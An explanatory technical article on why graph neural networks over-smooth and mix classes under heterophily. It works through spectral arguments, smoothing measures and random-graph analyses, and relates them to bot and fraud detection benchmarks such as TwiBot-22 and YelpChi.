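# Over-smoothing in graph neural networks when neighbours differ, and what it means for detecting bots and fraudulent accounts

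## How does a graph network classify an account?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as papers that cite other papers or people who follow other people. To classify an item, the model combines that item's own properties with those of the items it links to. Researchers use such models to find bots, fake reviewers and fraudulent customers. They reason that an account can easily copy a genuine profile but still has to connect to somebody, and that its connections may expose it.

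The approach has two known weaknesses. Repeatedly combining information from neighbours makes all the items in a network look alike, an effect called over-smoothing. And when most of an account's neighbours belong to a different class, a condition called heterophily, a single round of combining can erase the features that distinguish the account. A bot's operator might therefore hope to hide it by connecting it mostly to real people.

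### Accounts as a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. In *TwiBot-20*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) describe a dataset from Twitter, now X, in which every account is a node and every follow is an edge. A node's degree is the number of edges it has. Its features are numbers that describe the account on its own. The dataset includes 38 profile items for each account, such as the follower count and whether Twitter has verified the account, along with its latest 200 tweets, which a language model can turn into further numbers. The label, "human" or "bot", is what a detector has to predict.

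A follow has a direction, but the standard graph model treats every edge as mutual unless the designer keeps "follows" and "followed by" as separate kinds of edge. Treating follows as mutual helps bots disguise themselves, because a bot can follow a thousand human users without their approval and each of them becomes its neighbour in the graph.

Labels are scarce because somebody has to inspect each account. In TwiBot-20, only 11,826 of the 229,573 accounts have labels. Node classification means predicting the missing labels from the features of all the nodes, the edges between them and the known labels. Training adjusts the model to reduce its error on the labelled accounts only. The unlabelled accounts still contribute, because the model uses their features and edges to predict the labels of nearby accounts.

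### One layer of a graph convolutional network

The usual starting point is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. It stacks a few layers of identical form. In the notation of Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, one layer is:

H′ = σ(Ã H W)

H is a table with one row per account. Each row is that account's node representation, the network's list of numbers for the account at that layer. For the first layer, H is X, the table of raw features, and H′ is the table that each layer outputs. W is a grid of weights learned in training. Multiplying by W recombines the columns, so "many tweets a day" and "few followers" might merge into one score, and the same W applies to every account. The function σ is nonlinear, typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

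Ã carries the graph. To build it, start from a square table A that has a 1 wherever two accounts share an edge and a 0 everywhere else. Add a 1 for each account's link to itself, so that the account keeps part of its own representation. Then divide the entry for accounts i and j by √((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)), where d is the degree. (Kipf and Welling write Ã for the table before this division, a trap for anyone moving between papers.) For a single account i, the layer reads:

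hᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ hⱼ W / √((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)) )

The sum covers the account itself and its direct neighbours. Each layer updates every node from its neighbours in this way, a process called message passing.

Suppose a bot posts eight times an hour and has three human neighbours who almost never post, so their value is 0. Each of those humans has two other human neighbours, also at 0. The bot and its three neighbours then all have degree 3, and every weight between them is 1/4. Ignoring W and σ, the bot's new value is (8 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. Each of its three neighbours also moves to 2, because each receives a quarter of the bot's 8. After one layer, this feature no longer separates the bot from its neighbours.

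Much of the theory drops σ. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, suspected that most of a GCN's benefit comes from the local averaging and not from the nonlinear steps between layers. With those steps removed, the weight grids of all the layers collapse into one, and a network of K layers becomes:

H = Ãᴷ X W

A final function, softmax, turns the resulting scores into class probabilities. The model now consists of a fixed smoothing of the features, which needs no training, followed by an ordinary linear classifier. Wu and colleagues found that it roughly matched the full GCN on citation and social networks. Each added layer multiplies by Ã once more, so K layers bring in information from accounts up to K steps away.

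### The same network without the graph

Without Ã, the layer becomes σ(H W), which is a layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP classifies each account from that account's own features alone, so it is the natural baseline for any graph model. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (Luan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) compares each graph model with the MLP that remains when the averaging is removed, and treats the difference in performance as the contribution of the graph.

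A GCN can be much more accurate than an MLP on citation networks. Kipf and Welling trained both on 20 labelled papers per subject and had them predict the subjects of other papers. The GCN got 81.5% right on Cora and the MLP 55.1%, compared with 70.3% and 46.5% on Citeseer, and 79.0% and 71.4% on Pubmed. Papers tend to cite others on their own subject. In Cora, 81% of the edges join two papers on the same subject, so averaging mostly combines papers that belong together and reduces random variation between them. Edges in a network of bots and humans may not join accounts of the same kind as often.

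### Homophily ratios, and how rare classes distort them

The 81% is a homophily ratio. The edge version is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. The node version is the share of a node's neighbours that are in the same class as the node, and researchers often average it over the whole graph. Values near 1 mean homophily, and low values mean heterophily.

Both averages mislead when one class is rare. A network of 1,000 accounts with ten links each has 5,000 edges. If 50 of the accounts are bots that link only to humans, 500 edges join a bot to a human and the other 4,500 join two humans. The edge ratio is then 4,500/5,000 = 0.90, which looks strongly homophilic even though no bot has a bot neighbour. The average of the node ratios is also 0.90, because 950 of the 1,000 accounts are human. If the bots linked only to one another instead, the edge ratio would be 1.00, so the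 bots' choice of links can change it by at most 0.10.

Two corrected measures deal with this. Class homophily, as Luan and colleagues define it, works out for each class the share of its edge ends that lead to the same class, subtracts the class's share of all nodes and sets negative results to zero, then adds up the results and divides the sum by the number of classes minus one. In the example it comes to 0. Adjusted homophily compares the edge ratio with the value that random linking would give:

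(edge ratio − Σ p²) / (1 − Σ p²)

Here p is a class's share of all edge ends, which is 0.95 for genuine accounts and 0.05 for bots. The squares of these shares sum to 0.905, so the adjusted value is (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05. An edge ratio of 0.90 is therefore slightly less than chance would produce. The simplest safeguard is to report the node ratio for the bots alone, which here is 0.

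Real graphs show similar gaps between measures. Luan and colleagues report an edge ratio of 0.62 and an average node ratio of 0.10 for genius, a two-class graph with 421,961 nodes. The GCN reached 83.3% accuracy on it and the matching MLP 86.6%, so the averaging lowered accuracy even though the edge ratio alone would suggest a mildly favourable graph.

### Which accounts, and which data

Bots and fraudulent accounts are adversarial, meaning that their operators want a detector to classify them as genuine. Most of the research concerns social bots, fake reviewers and payment fraudsters. Social bots are automated accounts that pass for people, and some exist to interfere in elections or spread propaganda. Fake reviewers post spam to promote or discredit a product. Payment fraudsters exploit banks and online merchants. *A Survey on Learning from Graphs with Heterophily* (Gong, Cheng and colleagues,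 2024) gives the social bot as a typical case of heterophily, since bots tend to connect to users and not to other bots, but it illustrates this with a toy example rather than measured data.

Five public datasets recur. The Twitter figures below come from *TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022). The sizes of the two review datasets come from *Mitigating Message Imbalance in Fraud Detection with Dual-View Graph Representation Learning* (2025), and the description of their labels comes from *SEFraud* (2024).

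| Dataset | What a node is | Size | Adversarial share | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | Twitter account | 5,301 | 63% | Collected as genuine accounts and fake followers |
| TwiBot-20 | Twitter account | 229,580 (11,826 labelled) | 56% of those labelled | Crowd workers, then manual checks |
| TwiBot-22 | Twitter account | 1,000,000 | 14% | Models guided by 1,000 expert judgements |
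| YelpChi | Review of a hotel or restaurant | 45,954 | 14.5% | Yelp's own spam filter |
| Amazon | Reviewer of musical instruments | 11,944 | 9.5% | Votes on how helpful the reviews were |

Several of these labels are proxies. In the Amazon data, a user is labelled a "fraudster" if fewer than 20% of voters found their reviews helpful, so the label may also apply to honest but dull reviewers. YelpChi classifies reviews, not accounts, and links them if they share an author, or if they concern the same product and share a star rating or a month. TwiBot-22's labels were produced by combining hand-written rules with seven trained classifiers, three of which were graph neural networks, including a GCN. Although the labels agreed with held-out expert judgements 90.5% of the time, the benchmark may overstate how well graph models perform because graph models helped to label it.

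Payment data are harder to obtain because banks seldom publish them. *SEFraud* used simulated records based on the statistics of a large Chinese bank.

The public sets are also ageing. TwiBot-22 dates from early 2022, before ChatGPT, and *Let Relations Speak* (2026) still tests on Amazon and YelpChi.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of accounts that a detector classifies correctly. In the network of 1,000 accounts with 50 bots, a program that labels every account human is 95% accurate but catches no bots. A detector that flags 60 accounts, 30 of them bots, misses 20 bots and wrongly flags 30 humans, so it is also 95% accurate.

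F1 tells the two apart. It combines precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, with recall, the share of bots that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The real detector has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.60, so its F1 is about 0.55. The program that always answers "human" scores 0. F1 does not include correctly cleared humans, so a large majority class cannot inflate it.

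Feng and colleagues ran 35 detectors on their TwiBot-22 dataset. One of them, NameBot, uses only the username. It reached 70.6% accuracy but an F1 of just 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, so it found almost no bots. To test what the graph adds, they also replaced the graph layers of a detector called BotRGCN with an MLP on the same features. Accuracy on TwiBot-22 fell from 79.7% to 75.4%, but F1 fell from 57.5 to 41.2, so the graph helped catch bots far more than the accuracy figures suggest.

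Unlike F1, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the score above which the detector flags an account. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (2020), a plain GCN trained on 40% of the Yelp data had an AUC of 0.52, compared with 0.74 on Amazon.

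AUC can also mislead, because it doesn't account for how rare bots are. A detector that flags 80% of bots and only 10% of humans has a respectable AUC, but among 1,000 accounts, 50 of them bots, it would catch 40 bots and wrongly flag 95 humans. Precision also falls when a detector moves from a benchmark to a platform where bots are rarer. Bots make up more than half of the labelled accounts in Cresci-2015 and TwiBot-20, while *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) cites an estimate of 9–15% for Twitter as a whole in 2017. An F1 score from either dataset is therefore likely to overstate how well a detector would perform in real use.

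### Two effects that are easy to confuse

Over-smoothing occurs when the representations of all the accounts in a network converge, whatever their class, as message-passing layers accumulate. Class mixing occurs when a bot's representation is averaged with those of human neighbours, which can weaken the signal of its class after only one layer.

The literature often treats these problems as one. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More*, argue that loosely worded general claims about them have made it hard to tell which one a given paper addresses. The difference matters in practice for account detection, because Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers and most detectors use about that many. The bot with three human neighbours lost its distinguishing number in the first layer, when the humans two steps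 away from it were still at 0.

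## Why do node representations converge when averaging is repeated?

Over-smoothing results from the arithmetic of repeated averaging, which is easiest to follow in a network without weights or activation functions. With k layers, such a network multiplies the features by the same averaging matrix k times.

### Three accounts in a line

Suppose account A links to B and B links to C, but A and C have no link. In each layer, every account takes the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values. A and C each average two numbers and B averages three, so the averaging matrix P has the rows (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). If A starts at 1 and the others at 0, the values develop like this:

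| Layers | A | B | C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.347 | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.317 | 0.285 | 0.255 | 0.0625 |
| Limit | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

The gap halves with every layer, and all three values approach 2/7. To see why, split the starting values into three patterns:

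(1, 0, 0) = 2/7 × (1, 1, 1) + 1/2 × (1, 0, −1) + 1/14 × (3, −4, 3)

Averaging changes the size of each pattern but not its shape. A pattern with this property is an eigenvector of P, and the factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. The pattern (1, 1, 1) stays as it is, because the average of equal numbers is the same number, so its eigenvalue is 1. The pattern (1, 0, −1) becomes (1/2, 0, −1/2), so its eigenvalue is 1/2. The eigenvalue of (3, −4, 3) is −1/6. After k layers the values are therefore:

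2/7 × (1, 1, 1) + 1/2 × (1/2)ᵏ × (1, 0, −1) + 1/14 × (−1/6)ᵏ × (3, −4, 3)

The last term is negligible after two or three layers. The middle term, which accounts for the whole gap between A and C, halves with each layer, so the representations approach the constant term.

### Why exactly one pattern survives

The same split works for any network with mutual links. No eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged. The constant pattern always has an eigenvalue of 1. The other patterns die out only if none of them has an eigenvalue of 1 or −1, which is guaranteed when the network is connected and its nodes have self-loops.

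If averaging leaves a pattern of values unchanged, the account with the highest value must have an average equal to that maximum. This is possible only if all its neighbours also have the maximum value, and the same then applies to their neighbours. In a connected network, every account must therefore have the same value. In a network of separate pieces, each piece settles on its own value. A ring of fake accounts linked only to one another would become uniform, but could remain different from everyone else.

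An eigenvalue of −1 would make the values flip back and forth forever. This can happen without self-loops, the links from each account to itself. In the line of three, A and C would then copy B, and B would take the average of A and C. The values would go from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1/2, 0), then to (1/2, 0, 1/2), then back to (0, 1/2, 0), and would keep alternating. Guan and Shi (2025), in *Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy*, give a similar case with four accounts in two pairs, where each account links to both members of the other pair. Such flipping occurs only in bipartite networks, which split into two sides with every link running between them. A self-loop prevents it, because an account can flip to the opposite of its own value only if every value it averages is already that opposite, and its own value is not.

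The limit, 2/7, is the long-run chance of finding a random walker at A. At each step, the walker picks at random among the current account and its neighbours, and the entries of Pᵏ are the chances of finding the walker at each account after k steps. As k grows, those chances approach 2/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 2/7 for C, wherever the walk began. Each account's final value is therefore the same weighted average of all the starting values, with weights proportional to degree plus one. If B had started at 1 instead of A, every account would have ended at 3/7.

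### A GCN keeps the degree

A GCN's matrix Ã weights each link by the degrees of the two accounts, so it does not take a plain average. Karol (2026), in *Exploring Oversmoothing with Householder Matrices*, sets out how the two versions relate:

Ã = D^(1/2) P D^(−1/2)

D is a table with each account's degree d plus one on the diagonal. Applying Ã is the same as dividing each account's value by √(d + 1), taking the plain average, and multiplying by √(d + 1). In stacked layers, the multiplication at the end of one layer cancels the division at the start of the next. Ã and the plain average therefore have the same eigenvalues and converge at the same speed.

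Under plain averaging every account ends with the same value, but in a GCN the final values are proportional to √(d + 1), where d is the account's number of links. For the line of three, this gives 0.286, 0.350 and 0.286. An account with 999 links would end at ten times the value of one with nine. This ratio is the same for every feature, so all the representations become scaled copies of a single list of numbers and differ only by degree.

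Li, Han and Wu (2018) proved both limits in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, the paper that named over-smoothing. (The printed theorem has the inverse of the square root, apparently a slip, since the surrounding text has the square root.) They recognised the GCN's averaging step as a form of Laplacian smoothing, an older technique that moves each point towards the average of its neighbours.

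### The shape of the network sets the speed

The pattern with the second-largest eigenvalue fades last, so that eigenvalue determines how many layers the convergence takes. Guan and Shi prove a decay rate that depends on the spectral gap, the distance between the second-largest eigenvalue and 1.

Suppose a graph has two groups of ten accounts, with every account linked to all the others in its group and a single edge joining the groups. The second eigenvalue of the averaging matrix is about 0.983, so the difference between the groups takes about 41 layers to halve. Within each group, the nine accounts without an outside link become identical after one layer because they all average over the same ten accounts. This can help a classifier when those accounts belong to one class.

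After two layers, the depth typical of account detectors, 97% of the difference between the groups remains, compared with a quarter in the line of three. How far representations converge in a shallow network therefore depends on how the nodes are linked, and the theorems about infinite depth do not by themselves imply over-smoothing at two layers.

### Adding weights and activation functions

Li and colleagues proved their convergence results for averaging alone, but they also ran complete GCNs, with random untrained weights, on a network of 34 karate club members in two factions. The factions separated fairly well with two layers, but their points mixed with three, four and five. This showed the effect in a complete GCN, though on a tiny network with many links between the two factions.

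Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, extended the proof to networks with weights and the ReLU activation. They measure the distance between a table of representations and the set of fully collapsed tables, in which accounts of the same connected piece differ only through their degree. After l layers:

distance after l layers ≤ (sλ)ˡ × distance at the start

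λ is the largest eigenvalue, ignoring signs, among those other than 1. s is the largest singular value of any layer's weight grid W, meaning the most by which W can stretch a list of numbers. The bound comes from following one layer through its three operations. Averaging multiplies the distance by at most λ, and the weights multiply it by at most s. ReLU cannot increase it, because the surviving pattern contains only positive numbers, so replacing negative numbers with zero never moves a table further from the collapsed set.

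If sλ is below 1, the distance falls exponentially. In the line of three, λ is 1/2, so collapse is guaranteed when s is below 2. With s = 1.5, at most 5.6% of the original distance is left after ten layers. In the network of two groups, λ is 0.983, so the guarantee holds only when s is below about 1.017. Oono and Suzuki also studied random networks in which every pair of accounts has the same chance of a link. When such a network is large and dense enough, the GCN will very probably collapse even if the weights are as large as a constant times roughly the square root of the average degree.

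The result is an upper bound, so it does not determine whether representations converge when sλ is 1 or more. Earlier theorists took it to mean that large weights could push accounts' representations apart, which some called over-separation.

### Does attention prevent it?

A graph attention network, or GAT, replaces the fixed averaging weights with weights computed from the accounts' current representations. It scores each neighbour and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In principle, the network could learn to give some neighbours large weights and others weights near zero, and some researchers expected this to stop the convergence.

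Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks* that attention does not prevent node representations from converging if four assumptions hold. The network is connected and either is not bipartite or has self-loops, the attention scoring function is continuous, the products of the layers' weights stay bounded, and the activation function never increases a number's magnitude or flips its sign. ReLU and most other common activations meet the last condition.

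The proof relies on softmax giving every existing link a share above some fixed minimum ε > 0 in every layer, which holds if the representations, and therefore the scores, stay bounded. For example, if an account averages itself and three neighbours, and scores one neighbour 5 points below the rest, that neighbour's share falls to about 0.2%, not to zero.

In the line of three with self-loops, the representations converge because each account draws at least a share ε from B in each layer. The range between the highest and lowest values shrinks by at least the fraction ε per layer, however the remaining shares change. With ε at 0.2%, halving the range could take about 300 layers. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the loss as exponential, though potentially slower than in a GCN. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, adds that convergence is slower when attention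 concentrates on a few neighbours and faster when it spreads evenly.

The theorem does not apply to a detector that removes suspicious links instead of giving them a small share of the average, or to one whose weights grow without limit.

### Rank collapse, the more general result

Over-separation is judged by absolute distance, which can grow even as accounts become more similar relative to the size of their values. If each layer of the three-account network also multiplies every value by 3, sλ is 1.5 and Oono and Suzuki's bound no longer guarantees convergence. After ten layers the gap between A and C has grown from 1 to about 58, but their values are now around 16,900, so the gap is only 0.3% of their size.

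In *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks*, Roth and Liebig (2023) prove that this happens for any weights. Because the same W applies to every account, it cannot turn a (1, 0, −1) pattern across accounts into a constant one. Each layer changes the relative strength of two patterns only by the ratio of their eigenvalues. In the line of three, each layer halves the strength of the A–C pattern relative to the constant pattern, whatever weights the network learns.

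The one exception is when the weights cancel the dominant pattern, for instance by subtracting one feature from another that has the same network-wide average. Roth and Liebig show that the probability of such a cancellation falls exponentially with depth. They also argue that training would be unlikely to find one and that a small change in the input would undo it. Their proof covers networks that have no activation functions and use a symmetric averaging matrix like a GCN's.

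As one pattern comes to dominate, every feature approaches a multiple of it, so the table of representations approaches rank one. Roth and Liebig call this rank collapse. Over-smoothing is the special case in which the dominant pattern is smooth, with similar values for linked accounts. If each layer instead replaced an account's value with its difference from the GCN average, the largest eigenvalue in the line of three would be 7/6. Its pattern gives B the opposite sign to A and C, so neighbours would differ strongly. Every feature would still approach a multiple of that pattern, and A and C would become indistinguishable.

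A later dissertation, *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (Roth, 2025), separates two causes of convergence. In shared component amplification, a layer favours the same pattern in every feature, and this happens from the first layer. In component dominance, one pattern increasingly outweighs all others as layers are repeated. A two-layer account detector is therefore fully subject to the first but only slightly to the second.

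These results describe the effect of averaging for any given set of weights. They don't establish how much of the collapse seen in practice comes from the averaging and how much from the weights and activations. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica point out that no proof shows collapse to be inevitable under realistic training, and that many experiments use networks whose weights are frozen at random values.

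### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers usually track over-smoothing with a single number per layer. The most common is the Dirichlet energy, the sum over all edges of the squared difference between the two linked accounts' representations:

E(H) = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over edges

The sum of squared differences between linked nodes is zero in a connected network exactly when all representations are identical. In the line of three nodes, it starts at 1 and falls to 0.139, 0.032 and 0.008 over three layers. It soon drops by about three quarters per layer because the differences roughly halve before being squared.

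Many papers divide each representation by the square root of the account's degree, or of the degree plus one when the model has self-loops, before computing the energy. At the GCN's limit of 0.286, 0.350 and 0.286, this degree-adjusted energy is zero, while the plain energy is 0.008. The plain energy would therefore never show complete smoothing, even though the representations had lost all information except degree.

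Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra (2023) define over-smoothing using measures of this kind in *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*. A valid measure must be zero exactly when all representations are equal, and the measure of a sum must not exceed the sum of the measures. Over-smoothing means that the measure falls to zero exponentially as layers are added. They gave random features to the accounts or papers in three networks and passed these through a GCN, a GAT and GraphSAGE, which combines a node's own representation with a summary of its neighbours'. The energy reached zero, to the computer's precision, within 64 layers in every case.

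Roth and Liebig found a simpler explanation for such curves. On Cora, with random weights, the energy fell in step with the overall size of the representations, and neither went to zero when they doubled all the weights. They conclude that the energy had vanished only because the random weights were shrinking every value towards zero. This also explains why some papers reported that a GCN converges to a constant and others that it converges to a pattern set by degree. In a connected network whose degrees vary, both can be true only if every value is zero. The same objection applies to Guan and Shi's test, which also used untrained networks and an energy that does not correct for size.

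Mean average distance (MAD) compares the directions of representations, so their size does not affect it. For each node, it adds up one minus the cosine of the angle between the node's representation and each neighbour's, then averages these totals over all nodes. It therefore does not detect differences in length between representations that point the same way. Rusch and colleagues note that MAD is always zero when there is a single feature and all values are positive. In the line of three, it is already zero after two layers, although A is at 0.417 and C at 0.167.

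Kelesis, Fotakis and Paliouras (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Embedding Norms and Singular Values to Oversmoothing*, measure over-smoothing with the squared distances between all pairs of nodes, which depend on the lengths of the representations as well as the angles between them. In their experiments, a network could not learn when the representations had shrunk close to zero, but when the representations were long, small angles between the classes were enough for it to learn.

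The Rayleigh quotient corrects the energy for size by dividing it by the sum of the squares of all the representations:

RQ(H) = E(H) / ‖H‖²

Multiplying every value by a constant leaves it unchanged. The three-account network shows what difference this makes when each layer also multiplies the values by a weight w. After ten layers:

| Weight w | Gap between A and C | Dirichlet energy | Rayleigh quotient | MAD |
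|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00000095 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1 | 0.00098 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 3 | 57.7 | 1,663 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |

The three networks hold the same information, since their outputs differ only in scale. But the first has collapsed and the last has exploded if they are judged by the energy.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica found the same disagreement on Cora, in networks with ordinary or doubled weights, over 50 random starts. The GCN's Dirichlet energy collapsed with ordinary weights and exploded with doubled weights, but its Rayleigh quotient stayed roughly flat in both cases. The Rayleigh quotients of the GAT and GraphSAGE fell with depth. The energy of GIN, which sums over neighbours instead of averaging, exploded even with ordinary weights. They interpreted the GCN's flat quotient as a sign that its representations were changing in scale and not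 necessarily smoothing.

The curve could also be read another way. Its Rayleigh quotient uses the plain energy, which is not adjusted for degree, and a GCN's limit varies with degree. In the line of three, a GCN's plain quotient levels off at 0.029, even though the accounts' representations retain only information about degree. The degree-adjusted quotient goes to zero. A GAT's limit is a constant, so its plain quotient does fall to zero, which matches the direction of the curve on Cora. A flat quotient therefore shows that a GCN has escaped over-smoothing only if the measure is zero at the GCN's limit.

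## Why does a little averaging help before more of it hurts?

Averaging removes random differences between accounts of the same class, which makes the classes easier to tell apart, but it also shrinks the difference between the classes, which has the opposite effect. The theorems about infinite depth describe only the end point, where both kinds of difference have disappeared. Theorists use random networks, in which they can calculate both, to find out which disappears faster over the first few layers.

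### A random network with two classes

*A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard model called the contextual stochastic block model. It has N accounts, split equally between two classes. Two accounts share a link with probability p if they are in the same class, and with a smaller probability q if they are not. Each account has a single feature, which equals its class mean (μ₁ or μ₂) plus random noise with variance σ².

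Each layer replaces an account's value with the plain average of its neighbours' values, with no self-loops. After the last layer, a threshold sorts the accounts into two classes.

### The gap between the classes shrinks at a fixed rate

An account has on average Np/2 neighbours in its own class and Nq/2 in the other, so its expected homophily ratio is p/(p + q). After one layer the class means are:

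μ₁′ = (pμ₁ + qμ₂)/(p + q)

μ₂′ = (pμ₂ + qμ₁)/(p + q)

Subtracting one from the other gives the new gap:

μ₂′ − μ₁′ = (p − q)/(p + q) × (μ₂ − μ₁)

Each further layer multiplies the gap by the same factor. The factor is 1/2 if three quarters of an account's neighbours belong to its own class and 0.8 if 90% do, and it falls to 0 as q approaches p. This shrinking of the gap is class mixing, and it acts at full strength from the first layer. The formula uses expected numbers of neighbours, so it is more accurate in densely linked networks.

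### The noise falls quickly, then stops

After any number of layers, an account's value is a weighted average of the original values. The variance of its noise is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. An account that averages 15 neighbours gives each a weight of 1/15, so its noise variance drops to 15 × (1/15)² × σ² = σ²/15. The next layer spreads the weights over the neighbours' neighbours, and the variance falls sharply again.

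Averaging can never reduce the variance of the noise below σ²/N, because the weights on the N accounts always add up to 1 and the sum of their squares is smallest when every weight is 1/N. Once an account's average covers the whole network, further layers bring in no new values and the noise hardly changes.

If some accounts have many more links than others, the noise stops falling sooner. Wu and colleagues show that the variance settles at σ² × Σd²/(Σd)², where d is each account's degree. In a network of 1,000 accounts where ten link to everyone and the rest link only to those ten, the final noise is no lower than that of an average over 39 accounts, because the ten hubs carry half the total weight.

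### Combining the two in one number

The z-score is half the gap between the class means divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With two equal classes, the best threshold lies midway between the means and classifies 50% of nodes correctly at z = 0, 84% at z = 1 and 98% at z = 2.

One of the test networks has 2,000 accounts, with p = 0.0114, q = 0.0038, class means of 1 and 1.5, and σ² = 1. An account has about 15 neighbours on average, 11 of them in its own class, and the gap between the class means halves with every layer. For a simple estimate of the noise, suppose each layer averages equally over 15 times as many accounts as the last, until it covers all 2,000.

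| Layers | Gap between class means | Accounts averaged | Noise (standard deviation) | z-score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.250 | 15 | 0.256 | 0.49 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.125 | 231 | 0.066 | 0.95 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.063 | 2,000 | 0.022 | 1.40 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.031 | 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.70 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.016 | 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.35 | 64% |
| 6 | 0.008 | 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.17 | 57% |

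Each of the first two layers cuts the noise by a factor of about four and the gap by a factor of two, so the z-score nearly doubles each time. From the fourth layer on, the noise stays the same while the gap keeps halving. After six layers, the classifier does worse than it would with no averaging.

The estimate is too optimistic because many paths through the network double back. For example, an account's neighbours' neighbours include the account itself, so the weights are not equal. Allowing for this lowers the peak to a z-score of about 0.7, or 76% accuracy, but the peak stays at around three layers.

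Detectors usually have many features. With m independent, equally informative features, the z-score at every depth is √m times as large as with one. The best depth stays the same, but the links improve accuracy less, because a classifier that ignored them would already reach 84% with 16 such features.

Wu and colleagues call the network over-smoothed once mixing outweighs denoising, which puts the z-score past its peak. Their definition is about classification and is separate from the convergence of representations, which begins at the first layer, even while accuracy is rising.

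### How many layers can help

The best depth depends on how soon an account's average covers the network. Wu and colleagues assume that the average number of neighbours grows faster than log N. If each layer multiplies the number of accounts reached by at least log N, it covers all N of them after n layers, where (log N)ⁿ = N. Solving for n gives the bound on useful depth:

n = log N / log log N, up to a constant factor

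The paper's figure for a million accounts is about 8, which matches base-10 logarithms (6/0.78 = 7.7). Natural logarithms give about 5 (13.8/2.63). The theorem leaves the constant factor open, so it does not settle which base to use, and the result is best treated as an order of magnitude.

The network's diameter, the largest number of steps between any two accounts, is a more direct guide. In this model it is roughly log N / log(Np), or about 3 for a million accounts with Np = 100.

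Real networks often do best with few layers. Kormann and colleagues trained GCNs with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers on seven datasets, and two layers gave the highest accuracy on all seven. On Cora, accuracy was 77.1% with two layers, 74.3% with four and 36.0% with eight.

Only part of that loss comes from averaging. In theory, a single trained weight in each layer scales the gap and the noise equally, so the z-score doesn't change. But when Wu and colleagues added trained weights to every layer, accuracy fell below its starting point after fewer layers than it did without them. Wider layers removed this difference on synthetic networks, but on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed they did so only up to ten layers. This suggests that deep GCNs lose some accuracy because they are hard to train.

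Wu and colleagues also measured the distances between class means and the variance within each class on the same three citation networks. Both fell with depth, and the variance levelled off after a few layers, as the model predicts.

### Keriven's account: communities contract before they merge

Keriven (2022), in *Not too little, not too much*, proves that some averaging helps in a different kind of random network. Each account has several hidden traits, and the classifier receives only part of this information. Accounts with more similar traits have stronger links.

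Suppose the accounts form two equally large classes, each scattered around its own centre with variance 1. An account's closest neighbours have the most weight in its average, and most of them lie towards the centre of its class, so the average is about halfway between the account and that centre. One step of averaging cuts the variance within each class to a quarter, while the two centres hardly move.

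Keriven measures the benefit by the mean squared error in predicting labels of +1 and −1. When regularisation (a penalty on large weights) is negligible, the error is s/(s + ν²), where s is the variance within a class and ν is the distance of each visible class centre from zero. With ν = 1, one averaging step lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.20. Endless averaging raises it to 1, the error from predicting the average label for every account. The proof requires the two class centres to be far apart in the hidden traits, but they may be close together in the visible ones. It covers the first step, and Keriven extrapolates to later ones.

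A second example, about predicting a number, shows when averaging fails. Each account has two hidden traits with variances of 2 and 1/2, and the visible feature is an equal mix of the two. If the number depends only on the first trait, the second acts as noise. One step of averaging shrinks the variances to 0.89 and 0.06. The second variance shrinks by a larger factor because linked accounts differ more in the second trait, relative to its overall spread. The share of the outcome that the feature cannot predict drops from 20% to 6%.

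If the outcome depends on a trait with variance 1/2 while the other trait has variance 1, the same averaging step raises the unpredictable share from 67% to 82%, and any further averaging raises it more. Averaging preserves what linked accounts share, so it helps only if the outcome depends on those shared traits.

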